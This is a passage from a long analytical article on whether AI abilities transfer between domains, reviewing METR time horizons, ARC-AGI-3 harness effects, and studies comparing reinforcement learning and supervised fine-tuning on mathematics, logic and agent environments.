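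Zhou and colleagues use the ratings, along with one for how hard the answer is to guess, to build a predictor they call an assessor. They report high predictive power both on new questions of familiar kinds and on tasks and benchmarks absent from the data used to build it. The second result is more relevant here. If a legal question and an engineering question with similar ratings are about equally hard for a model, then the two domains must draw on some of the same abilities. A developer could then use results from one domain to estimate performance in another that has few tests. But it wouldn't follow that training on engineering improves legal work, because the model may have learned the shared abilities separately in each domain.

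Such a predictor is likely to miss the strangest weaknesses. None of the 16 scales that *Scales++* lists covers seeing what is in a picture, so a question about an analogue clock might get low ratings on all of them. The car wash question probably would too, and the predictor would expect a strong model to get both right. If the model failed, that would be a useful sign that the scales had left something out, but somebody would first have to test it on those questions.

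### How long a task agents can do in different domains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The original measurements used software and research tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours. On those tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

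METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison beyond software. METR currently reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that other domains show similar exponential trends but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

This supports part of each position. The weaker domains are improving at a similar rate, but a similar rate doesn't let them catch up. If two domains have the same doubling time *T*, and the horizon in one is *R* times as long as in the other, the weaker domain is behind by

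*T* × log<sub>2</sub> *R*.

A hundredfold difference is about 6.64 doublings, so the lag is about 46 months if the doubling time is seven months and about 27 months if it is four. An agent could therefore improve quickly at everything and still be years behind in some kinds of work.

Epoch AI gives an example of how large the differences between domains can be. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeed at about 73% of them, while the best systems at the time managed a little over 40%, which suggests a time horizon of less than two minutes. The same systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. The OSWorld scores are old, so the example doesn't show how far apart the two domains are now.

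Parallel trends have the same problem as correlated scores. Horizons could rise together because general ability improved or because companies trained for every domain at once. METR also warns that a horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do than to what somebody who knows the organisation could do. Toner's colleague in the finance office has the kind of organisational knowledge that horizons don't reflect.

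### The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to test how well agents deal with things they haven't practised. It is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games need no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

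The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it.

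| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | Semi-private | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning turned off and a harness with better memory, Astra scored 34 points above its best result on the standard harness.

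Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. Most of the apparent gain, 54.9 points, remains when both models use the standard harness. The other 37.2 points came from giving Astra a different harness and a slightly different reasoning setting.

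There is a reasonable case for each harness. ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. OpenAI wants the test to match how its products work. A customer choosing an agent will care more about the score from OpenAI's harness, but a researcher measuring progress since March needs the one from the standard harness, which was also used in March.

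Even the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% doesn't show how Astra got better. Anyone can play the 25 public games, and a developer could make thousands of similar ones for reinforcement learning. Keeping the test games semi-private makes their solutions harder to memorise but doesn't stop a company from training on games of the same kind. The scores would also rise if Astra had become better at exploring and planning in general.

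Astra's efficient play is some evidence that it learned within the games. With the better memory, it used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of the levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. But Astra's efficiency could also come from practice with similar games, and the roughly 500 people in the comparison weren't selected for such practice. ARC Prize considers the result progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

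### Testing on release day

A cleaner test would measure a new model on the day of its release, in a domain that no developer has trained for. Epoch AI proposes a similar test, which would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models can't have seen rise with general capability. If the deep view is right, models with higher general scores should also do better on the unusual tasks. If they do no better, their other improvements probably came from more specific training.

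The testers should choose the domain before they see any results. Otherwise they are likely to pick one where models do badly, as Google researchers deliberately did for Humanity's First Exam. Epoch AI suspects that such benchmarks attract more attention anyway. The testers should also run older models on the same tasks with the same harness. A score of 40% means little by itself, but a rise from 10% to 40% across models released before the benchmark can't come from training for that benchmark.

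It is hard to know what counts as unusual because companies rarely publish their training data in enough detail. Even a game released after a model's training data ends may resemble what the model was trained on. OpenAI mentions a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game is a sequel, so the model may have learned a lot about how to play it from discussions of the original. One win also doesn't show how often the model would lose.

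Tests of this kind soon stop being useful. Companies can train on the tasks once they are public, and even with a private benchmark, developers learn which kind of task to train for. Testers would need new domains for each generation of models, preferably several at a time, since a gain in one might come from training they didn't know about. Even if a model improved in all of them, testers couldn't tell whether the cause was a larger model, better pretraining or more reinforcement learning. To separate those causes, researchers have to train models themselves and change one factor at a time.

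## Training a model to reason in one domain and testing it in others

Researchers can separate transfer from other causes of progress by training a copy of a model in one domain and comparing it with the original in other domains. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with questions that have a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and logic puzzles. They found that models often get better at mathematics after training in other subjects, but mostly need direct training to get better at logic and puzzles. They also found that the same mathematics training can help one model and harm another.

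All five used a form of RL called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, usually 8 or 16, and the training software raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average.

Nearly all the models in the training experiments belong to Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and have between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and their developers train them in many more domains, so the figures may not apply to them.

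### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 training questions in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it). They trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 questions from one domain at a time and tested each copy on 13 tasks from all six.

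The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they were trained on questions of the same kind. The pattern was much the same for the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models. From each training run, the researchers kept the version with the best average over all the tasks. This probably makes transfer look a little better than it would be for a developer who checked only the training domain.

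The difficulty of the task also mattered. Training in other domains helped much more with MATH500, a set of competition problems, than with the harder AIME contest. It did almost nothing for the tasks on which the models scored lowest before training, including the ARC-AGI puzzles.

Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The researchers then trained new copies of the same two models on the full collection and named these Guru as well. On Zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, the two Guru models scored 39.4% and 45.2%. Other groups had trained the same base models with RL on mathematics or science, and none of the resulting models scored above 1.2%. The data collections differed in other ways, but a gap this large is strong evidence that mathematics training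 doesn't teach a model to solve Zebra puzzles.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, with 5,000 training questions in each of four domains. Their logic questions are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives each copy's final accuracy, with its gain since the first training step in brackets.

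| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% (+25.7) | 19.6% (+9.0) | 30.3% (+9.0) | 5.9% (+3.8) |
| Science | 62.6% (+20.8) | 36.9% (+27.3) | 25.9% (+3.6) | 3.9% (+2.3) |
| Logic | 60.6% (+24.2) | 21.5% (+13.4) | 97.7% (+76.6) | 6.2% (+3.4) |
| Puzzles | 58.4% (+18.2) | 29.2% (+18.5) | 32.9% (+12.8) | 29.0% (+26.7) |

Logic training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, but the model trained on mathematics scored far lower on logic than the model trained on logic. Transfer between two domains can therefore be strong in one direction and weak in the other.

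Most of the improvement in the science column after training on mathematics or logic may have come from the model learning to state an answer properly. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The model started at around 10%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could recognise, and it was still below 25% after training.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, report that training a model in one domain produced some large gains in others. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate reasoning problems and check the answers. Training Qwen2.5-3B on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training it on algorithms raised algebra to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. But training on algebra or games lowered the score on ARC puzzles by about two percentage points.

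The researchers think the games taught the model to satisfy constraints, a skill that also helps in algebra. I find this hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which training on some games raised the model's score on a game it had not trained on from 0% to only 3.3%. If the model had learned a general way to handle constraints, I would expect it to improve more on a new game. It may instead have learned to work more carefully or present its answers better, which would help most in subjects it already knew something about. The results table also covers only 16 of the 29 possible pairings of a training domain with a different test domain.

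### Harder questions and training order

Training a model on harder questions can improve it in the domain it is trained on but make it worse in others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on all their mathematics questions and a second copy on mostly hard ones. The second copy scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% for the first. But on HumanEval, a set of short, easy programming exercises, it scored 73.1%, compared with 82.3% for the first. It also scored 3 points lower than the first on one test of reading tables, and 3.5 points higher on a harder one.

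The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues trained models in one domain and then another. Mathematics followed by science gave 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, although the model had practised the same subjects. (These scores come from a separate evaluation, in which training on mathematics alone gives 82.8%, so they aren't comparable with the table above.)

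The model had scored 38.3% after science training alone, so the later mathematics training took it back to about the level of guessing, possibly because the science questions were multiple-choice and most mathematics problems aren't. The model may have kept its scientific knowledge but stopped reliably answering by choosing an option.

The order of training made an even larger difference with three domains. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science produced an average score of 69%, while training on science, then mathematics, then logic produced 56%. In the second case, the model scored only 63.8% on logic even though it had just trained on it, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. The earlier training had apparently made logic harder to learn. Mixing the three domains produced the best average, 72%, and a logic score of 95.4%. Mixing is a sensible default for a developer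 who doesn't know how the domains will interact, although it produced a slightly lower mathematics score than training on mathematics alone.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

A model can also learn mathematics by SFT, in which it imitates worked solutions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with RL. They first tested more than 20 open models that various developers had trained to reason. Gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks better in models trained with RL than in models trained with SFT. Many of the SFT models had become worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

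Those models differed in size and training data as well as method, so the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right answer. For RL, they used only the correct answers, to set the model's rewards. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind. Its SFT scores are for the copy trained on the larger model's long reasoning.

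| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |
| After SFT | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. For each group of tests *g*, they calculate the average relative gain

Δ*R*<sub>g</sub> = average of (*R*<sub>after</sub> − *R*<sub>before</sub>)/*R*<sub>before</sub>,

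where *R* is the score on a test. The index is the gain in another group as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

TI<sub>g</sub> = 100 × Δ*R*<sub>g</sub>/Δ*R*<sub>mathematics</sub>.

An index of 50 means that the other group's relative gain was half that of mathematics. A negative index means that the other group got worse. For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 after RL and −41.2 after SFT.

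Dividing by the original score gives a lot of weight to tests on which the model started badly. On ACPBench, a planning test, RL raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. This one test accounts for most of the index for other reasoning. The published values are +79.6 for RL and +68.6 for SFT, but recalculating from the individual scores gives about +84 and +86, which would put SFT slightly ahead. Leaving out ACPBench reduces them to about +15 and −1.

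The index is also unstable when the gain in mathematics is small. A third copy learned from solutions without the long reasoning, and its average mathematics score rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%. Its index for other reasoning was +741.5, again because of ACPBench.

The contrast between RL and SFT is much more robust on tasks that need little reasoning. Without the test with the largest relative gain, the index would be about +5 for RL and −37 for SFT. This is good evidence that RL did less damage than SFT, but only weak evidence that it made the model better at these tasks.

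SFT also changed the model's choice of words much more than RL did. Huan and colleagues asked for an email telling a boss that the user was quitting. In the RL copy's response, 14 tokens had a different rank from the one the original model would have given them. The SFT copy's response had 158, including many like "Wait" and "Hmm" from the reasoning style it had imitated. RL reinforces answers the model already produces, so it plausibly disturbs other abilities less.

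### The same mathematics, two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on essentially the same mathematics problems and also trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on them. Both models improved on most mathematics tests. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell, though some of these changes were under one point.

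| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
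| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| WildGuardTest (refusing requests) | 74.0% → 66.3% | 77.1% → 75.9% |

Some of the difference may come from the models' earlier training. The Qwen model had only been pretrained, whereas Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions, so Qwen had more to gain from any practice at answering questions. Researchers would need to compare models at the same stage of training to find out how much of the difference depends on the model family.

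Even repeating the Qwen experiment gave different results. Huan and colleagues had found slight gains in following instructions and in spotting made-up claims, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues found losses of more than six points in both. The AIME 2024 score after RL was 55.7% in the earlier study and 33.1% in the later one. The studies differed in training length, among other things. Even before RL, the model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in the earlier study and 54.3% in the later one, which suggests that much of the earlier study's large gain on ACPBench came from how it ran the test.

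The drop in tool use matters because agents depend on tools. Before mathematics training, the Qwen model responded to a request for five facts about axolotls with one correct tool call. After training, it made the same call, but then asked for the tool's output, made up a continuation of the exchange and repeated the call. The grader marked this as wrong. The model still chose the right tool but no longer ended its turn after calling it.

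Some of the apparent forgetting after SFT is probably of this kind too. Both models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which asks for a "Yes" or "No" on whether an answer contains made-up information. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of zero must mean the grader didn't find valid answers. That would still be a serious failure in a product, but a developer may be able to fix it without reteaching the subject.

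Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its CodeContests score to 30.2%. It also raised its AIME 2024 score to 46.2%, from 33.1% with mathematics training alone. The programming problems may have helped with mathematics, although part of the difference could be variation between training runs.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also examined whether longer training would produce more transfer. One of the curves they fitted to the scores is

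*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + *B* ln(*C*/*C*<sub>ref</sub>),

where *C* is the computation used, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the untrained model's score, and *B* and *C*<sub>ref</sub> are constants. Each doubling of computation then adds the same number of points. For mathematics training and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, *B* is 1.28 points, so a doubling adds about 0.9. At that rate, going from 35.3% to 50% would take roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Programming problems would clearly be a better way to close that gap. The estimate is very rough, since the curves predicted later scores well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning.

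### Solving more problems or solving the same ones more often

A higher pass@1 can mean that the model solves new problems or that it solves the same ones more reliably. To distinguish these possibilities, Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each question and measured sampling coverage (pass@1024). The table gives the results before and after mathematics training.

| Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
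|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, GPQA | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Coverage fell in seven of the twelve combinations of model and test, often while pass@1 rose. Coverage rose most clearly on BoxNet, a planning task from Reasoning Gym that the untrained models rarely solved. Gemma's coverage there nearly doubled, even though its pass@1 fell.

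Several of these changes are weak evidence. A model that guessed at random on GPQA would find the right option within 16 attempts 99% of the time, so coverage at 1,024 attempts is almost no measure of scientific ability. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, and the change for Qwen depends on two of them in each year. Of the two questions it "lost" in 2024, the untrained model had solved one three times and the other once, in 1,024 attempts at each. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a single correct answer in that many attempts could easily be luck.

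The programming results are more convincing because a program seldom passes every test by chance. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The longest lists have about five billion pairs, too many for a program to go through one by one in the time allowed, but sorting the numbers first makes the sum quick to compute. The untrained Qwen model solved this problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, every program it wrote ran out of time. On another problem, about switching on lamps, its correct answers rose from 0 to 74. Overall, training removed 22 of the 377 problems from the model's coverage and added 12.

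Cheng, Hao and colleagues had also found that the effect on coverage depends on the model and the task. On AIME, their smaller Guru model had higher coverage than its base model with few attempts, but the base model caught up at 64 attempts. The larger Guru model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On Zebra puzzles, both Guru models had higher coverage than their base models. Sampling more randomly partly restored coverage with many attempts, which suggests that some of the missing answers had only become rare.

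### A model of how training changes strategies

To see what had changed, Cheng, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna sort answers to 240 questions by the strategy they used. In 16 attempts at a question, the untrained Qwen model used an average of 3.24 strategies and the model trained on mathematics used 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the untrained model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

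The researchers then built a mathematical model in which answering a problem *x* takes two steps. The language model picks a strategy *z* from a fixed list and then uses it to produce an answer *y*:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here π means probability. Training changes how often the model picks each strategy on the training problems, and the change carries over to a new problem *x*′ if the model represents the problems in a similar way. If φ(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents problem *x*, the overlap between the new problem and training problem *x*<sub>i</sub> is

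*c*<sub>i</sub> = φ(*x*′) · φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/‖φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>)‖<sup>2</sup>.

After training for time *t*, the probability of picking strategy *z* on the new problem is proportional to

π<sub>0</sub>(*z* | *x*′) × Π<sub>i</sub> [π<sub>t</sub>(*z* | *x*<sub>i</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*z* | *x*<sub>i</sub>)]<sup>c<sub>i</sub></sup>,

where π<sub>0</sub> is the probability before training. Suppose training makes a strategy ten times as likely on one training problem. With an overlap of 1, its weight on the new problem also grows tenfold. With an overlap of 0.5 it grows by √10, or about 3.2 times, and with an overlap of zero it stays the same.

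If training continues to its limit, only the strategies with the most support keep any probability. A strategy's support is the sum of the overlaps *c*<sub>i</sub> for all the training problems on which it works. The remaining strategies keep their original proportions, so the final probability of each one is its original probability divided by the sum of their original probabilities.

Suppose the model picks strategies A, B and C on a new problem with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ten training problems are all equally similar to the new one. A and B work on all ten, and C works on nine. In the limit, C disappears, although the model was often rewarded for using it. A then has a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and B has 0.375. The table compares this with SFT on solutions that all use A, which in the limit leaves only A.

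| The only strategy that works on the new problem | Success before training | After RL | After SFT on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The same training therefore helps on one problem and causes forgetting on another. If only C works, pass@16 falls from 1 − 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or 97%, to zero. SFT is riskier than RL in this example because it also eliminates B, which works as well as A on the training problems but never appeared in the solutions.

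Real training stops before the limit. If training has cut C's weight relative to A and B by a factor of 100 on the new problem, the model will still pick C about 0.25% of the time. Pass@16 is then 4%, but pass@1024 is 92%. A user would almost never get a correct answer, even though the model could still produce one.

Training can also increase coverage without teaching the model a new strategy, by making a rare strategy common. Suppose that before training, the only strategy that works has a probability of 0.1%, and the strategies that survive training have a combined probability of 1%. Training then raises the working strategy's probability to 10%, and pass@16 rises from 1.6% to 81%.

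Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that changes in pass@*N* depend mainly on problems that the model solves about once in *N* attempts. Suppose that RL removes every working strategy for at least 10% of the problems in a test, and that at most 2.5% of the problems had a success rate of 0.36% or less before training. Pass@1024 must then fall by more than 5 points, whatever happens to pass@1.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The representations φ stay frozen during training, whereas in a real model they change. The coverage results also assume that the language model carries out each strategy perfectly, so it succeeds whenever it picks one that works. The limit assumes a penalty for moving away from the original model that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Without any penalty, the trained model would keep only the working strategy that was most likely at the start, so B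 could disappear as well. Huan and colleagues trained without this penalty, as did Cheng, Hao and colleagues.

The model plausibly explains why gains and losses occur together. But the researchers did not use measured overlaps to predict which tests would improve, so the model has not yet been tested rigorously. It also can't explain every loss. For example, when Qwen added imaginary steps to a correct tool call, its problem seems to have been with stopping, not with choosing a strategy.

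### New skills or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new skills or brings out ones it already has. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite several results that support the second view. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL lose their advantage when the base model gets enough attempts. Other researchers improved Qwen's mathematics by training it with random rewards or on a single example. Neither contains enough information to teach much mathematics, so Qwen must already have had most of the ability. These effects are much weaker in other model families, which is another reason to be careful about results from Qwen.

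By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that prolonged RL finds strategies that the base model doesn't produce even with extensive sampling. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think their results fit both views. Pretraining data contain a lot of mathematics, code and science, so practice in any domain can bring those skills out. Logic puzzles are rarer, so the model has to learn to solve them during RL.

This is a reasonable explanation, but they didn't measure how often each kind of problem appears in the pretraining data. Difficulty could also explain some of the results, since AIME and MATH500 are both mathematics, but AIME gained much less from training on other domains.

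Coverage can't settle the question either. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as 0.29%, and RL may have amplified that rare success. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' mathematical model can't settle it because it assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start. I think most of the transfer to mathematics comes from skills the model already had, because training on knights and knaves helped nearly as much as training on mathematics. The rise from 21% to 98% on knights and knaves is more likely to reflect new learning, but it could also be a rare strategy becoming common.

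A model that now solves a problem 60% of the time may have solved it 0.01% of the time before RL, or never. The difference hardly matters to a user, but it matters a great deal to a developer who hopes that training in other domains will close a gap. If RL mainly brings out skills the model already had, training in mathematics can't help much with a task that pretraining barely covered.

Even RL on the task itself may not get started if the model almost never succeeds. In each training step, Cheng, Huang and colleagues had the model attempt 512 questions 16 times each, for 8,192 attempts. At that rate, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would have a success to learn from in most steps, but one that succeeds once in a million would have about two in the whole 200-step run.

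Developers can get round this by starting with easier versions of the task. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards, beginning with three-letter words and adding a letter whenever its success rate passed 70%. It learned faster than a model that practised on words of all lengths from the start, and it ended up better even at the longest words. But developers have to know about a gap before they can design easier exercises for it.

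## Training an agent in one environment and testing it in others

Unlike a model solving a mathematics problem, an agent has to act repeatedly, reading the result of each action and recovering from its mistakes. Five studies from 2026 examined whether practising this in one setting helps in others. Models trained in a single environment became much better there, but elsewhere they usually improved a little or got worse, sometimes much worse. Models trained on hundreds or thousands of varied tool tasks gained about 3 to 10 points on outside benchmarks. The two kinds of study also used very different models, so the variety of tasks isn't the only possible reason for the better results.

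### Gains in one environment and losses in the rest

For *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, researchers at Meta and three universities trained Llama 3.1 8B with RL in one of four text environments and tested it in the others. In the household environment, the agent does chores such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer. In the shopping environment, it looks for a product that matches a long description. The laboratory tasks include testing whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. The fourth environment is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The agent sees the puzzle as a list of coordinates.

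The original model almost never succeeded at shopping or laboratory tasks, so it had almost no ability in them to lose. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of RL on shopping, which raised its success rate on shopping to 34.4%, and the second with SFT on examples of laboratory, household and shopping tasks. They then trained copies of both models for 150 steps of RL, each in a single environment, and repeated every experiment three times.

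Training the first model on household tasks raised its success rate on them from 25.8% to 73.0% but lowered its success rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training on the puzzle lowered its shopping success by about as much. However, this model had only just learned to shop, and it may have lost that skill more easily than one learned in pretraining.

The second model lost less, but it lost something everywhere.

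| Trained on | Household | Shopping | Puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shopping | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Puzzle | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. RL may have removed strategies that the training tasks didn't reward, as in the strategy-selection account of forgetting, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

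### Longer observations and harder tasks

Training on laboratory tasks or the puzzle did less damage than training on household tasks. The researchers link this to how rich an environment's observations are and how difficult it is to plan in. They measure richness by the average number of characters the agent sees at each step, and planning difficulty by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

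| Environment | Characters per observation | Average steps | Rank for retaining other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Puzzle | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| Shopping | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The environments that rank highest have both long observations and high step counts. But with only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, and the researchers call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Step count is also a weak measure of planning, because it mostly reflects how often the starting model failed. That model failed about 78% of the household tasks, and those failures account for about 39 of the 42 steps.

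Similarity between environments was a poor predictor of how well training transferred. Household and laboratory tasks both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, yet the model trained on household tasks succeeded at 10.0% of laboratory tasks, compared with 13.0% for the model trained on the puzzle. Both scored below the starting model's 18.0%, so training on the puzzle only caused less forgetting than training on household tasks, although the researchers describe the result as stronger generalisation.

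Puzzle training might have done less damage only because the model had learned less from it. To check, the researchers doubled the puzzle training to 300 steps. This raised the model's gain on the puzzle to 68.4 points, more than the 60.6 points the household model had gained on household tasks. The puzzle model still did better than the household model at shopping (36.9% to 30.5%), but it lost its advantage in the laboratory because its score there fell to 9.7%.

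### Adding irrelevant text

A more informative experiment changed the observations but not the tasks. In half of the household attempts, the researchers inserted sentences about extra objects, such as a cracked mug near the sink. They added adverts and unsuitable products to the shop, and added unreachable objects, such as a pile of rubble behind a wall, to the puzzle.

The extra text improved 11 of the 15 scores outside the training environment and barely affected most scores inside it. After puzzle training, the first model scored 24.8% on shopping with the extra text and 15.0% without it. After shopping training, the second model scored 25.8% on household tasks with the extra text and 17.0% without it. That 25.8% was the only one of the 15 scores to end up above its starting level, so the extra text mainly reduces forgetting.

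The researchers conclude that richer observations cause better retention. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the added sentences made the observations both longer and less predictable, and the agent had to learn to ignore them. Adding the same long passage to every observation would help separate the effect of length from the effect of practice at ignoring distractions.

For the first model, the paper gives gains of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5% after training on household tasks, shopping and the puzzle, but the gains calculated from the success rates in the same table are about 20%, 22% and 30%. The percentages for the second model are correct.

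### Earlier examples and step-by-step reasoning

Comparing the two starting models gives some evidence that SFT protects skills from later training. After training on the puzzle, the first model's shopping score fell by 19.4 points and the second model's by 4.3. Shopping made up only about 4% of the second model's examples, and the examples included failed attempts, so a small amount of practice may be enough to protect a skill. But one model had learned to shop by RL and the other by imitation, which could explain part of the difference.

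SFT seems to have made the puzzle, which wasn't among the training examples, easier to forget. After household and shopping training, the first model's puzzle score rose slightly from 12.5% to 14.0% and 12.8%, respectively, while the second model's fell from 14.1% to 9.8% and 9.0%. Developers who use SFT to protect a chosen set of skills may therefore make a model more likely to lose the skills they left out.

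The paper is inconsistent about some of these results too. Its main table gives shopping scores after household training of 15.2% for the first model and 30.5% for the second, but its table on the effect of SFT gives 10.8% and 17.8%. The lower figures are probably a copying mistake, because they match results elsewhere in the paper for training on shopping and testing on household tasks. The second model retains more of its ability by either set of figures, but its advantage is much smaller with the lower ones.

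Reasoning before each action also seems to help models in environments they weren't trained in. After training on household tasks without reasoning, the first model scored slightly higher on those tasks (77.0% instead of 73.0%) but much lower on shopping (0.8% instead of 15.2%). After the same training, the second model scored 1.0% on shopping without reasoning and 30.5% with it. On the puzzle, however, models trained in other environments sometimes did better without reasoning.

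The researchers think that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in the training environment. That is plausible, but they switched off reasoning during both training and testing. The starting models might also have been worse at shopping without it, in which case training didn't cause all of the loss. The paper describes several of these falls as larger than 200%, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100%.

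### Different models, smaller losses

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a better outcome from a similar experiment. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments: the same shopping and household environments, and three others in which the agent searches for answers to questions, crafts items in a text version of Minecraft, or moves around a simple grid world.

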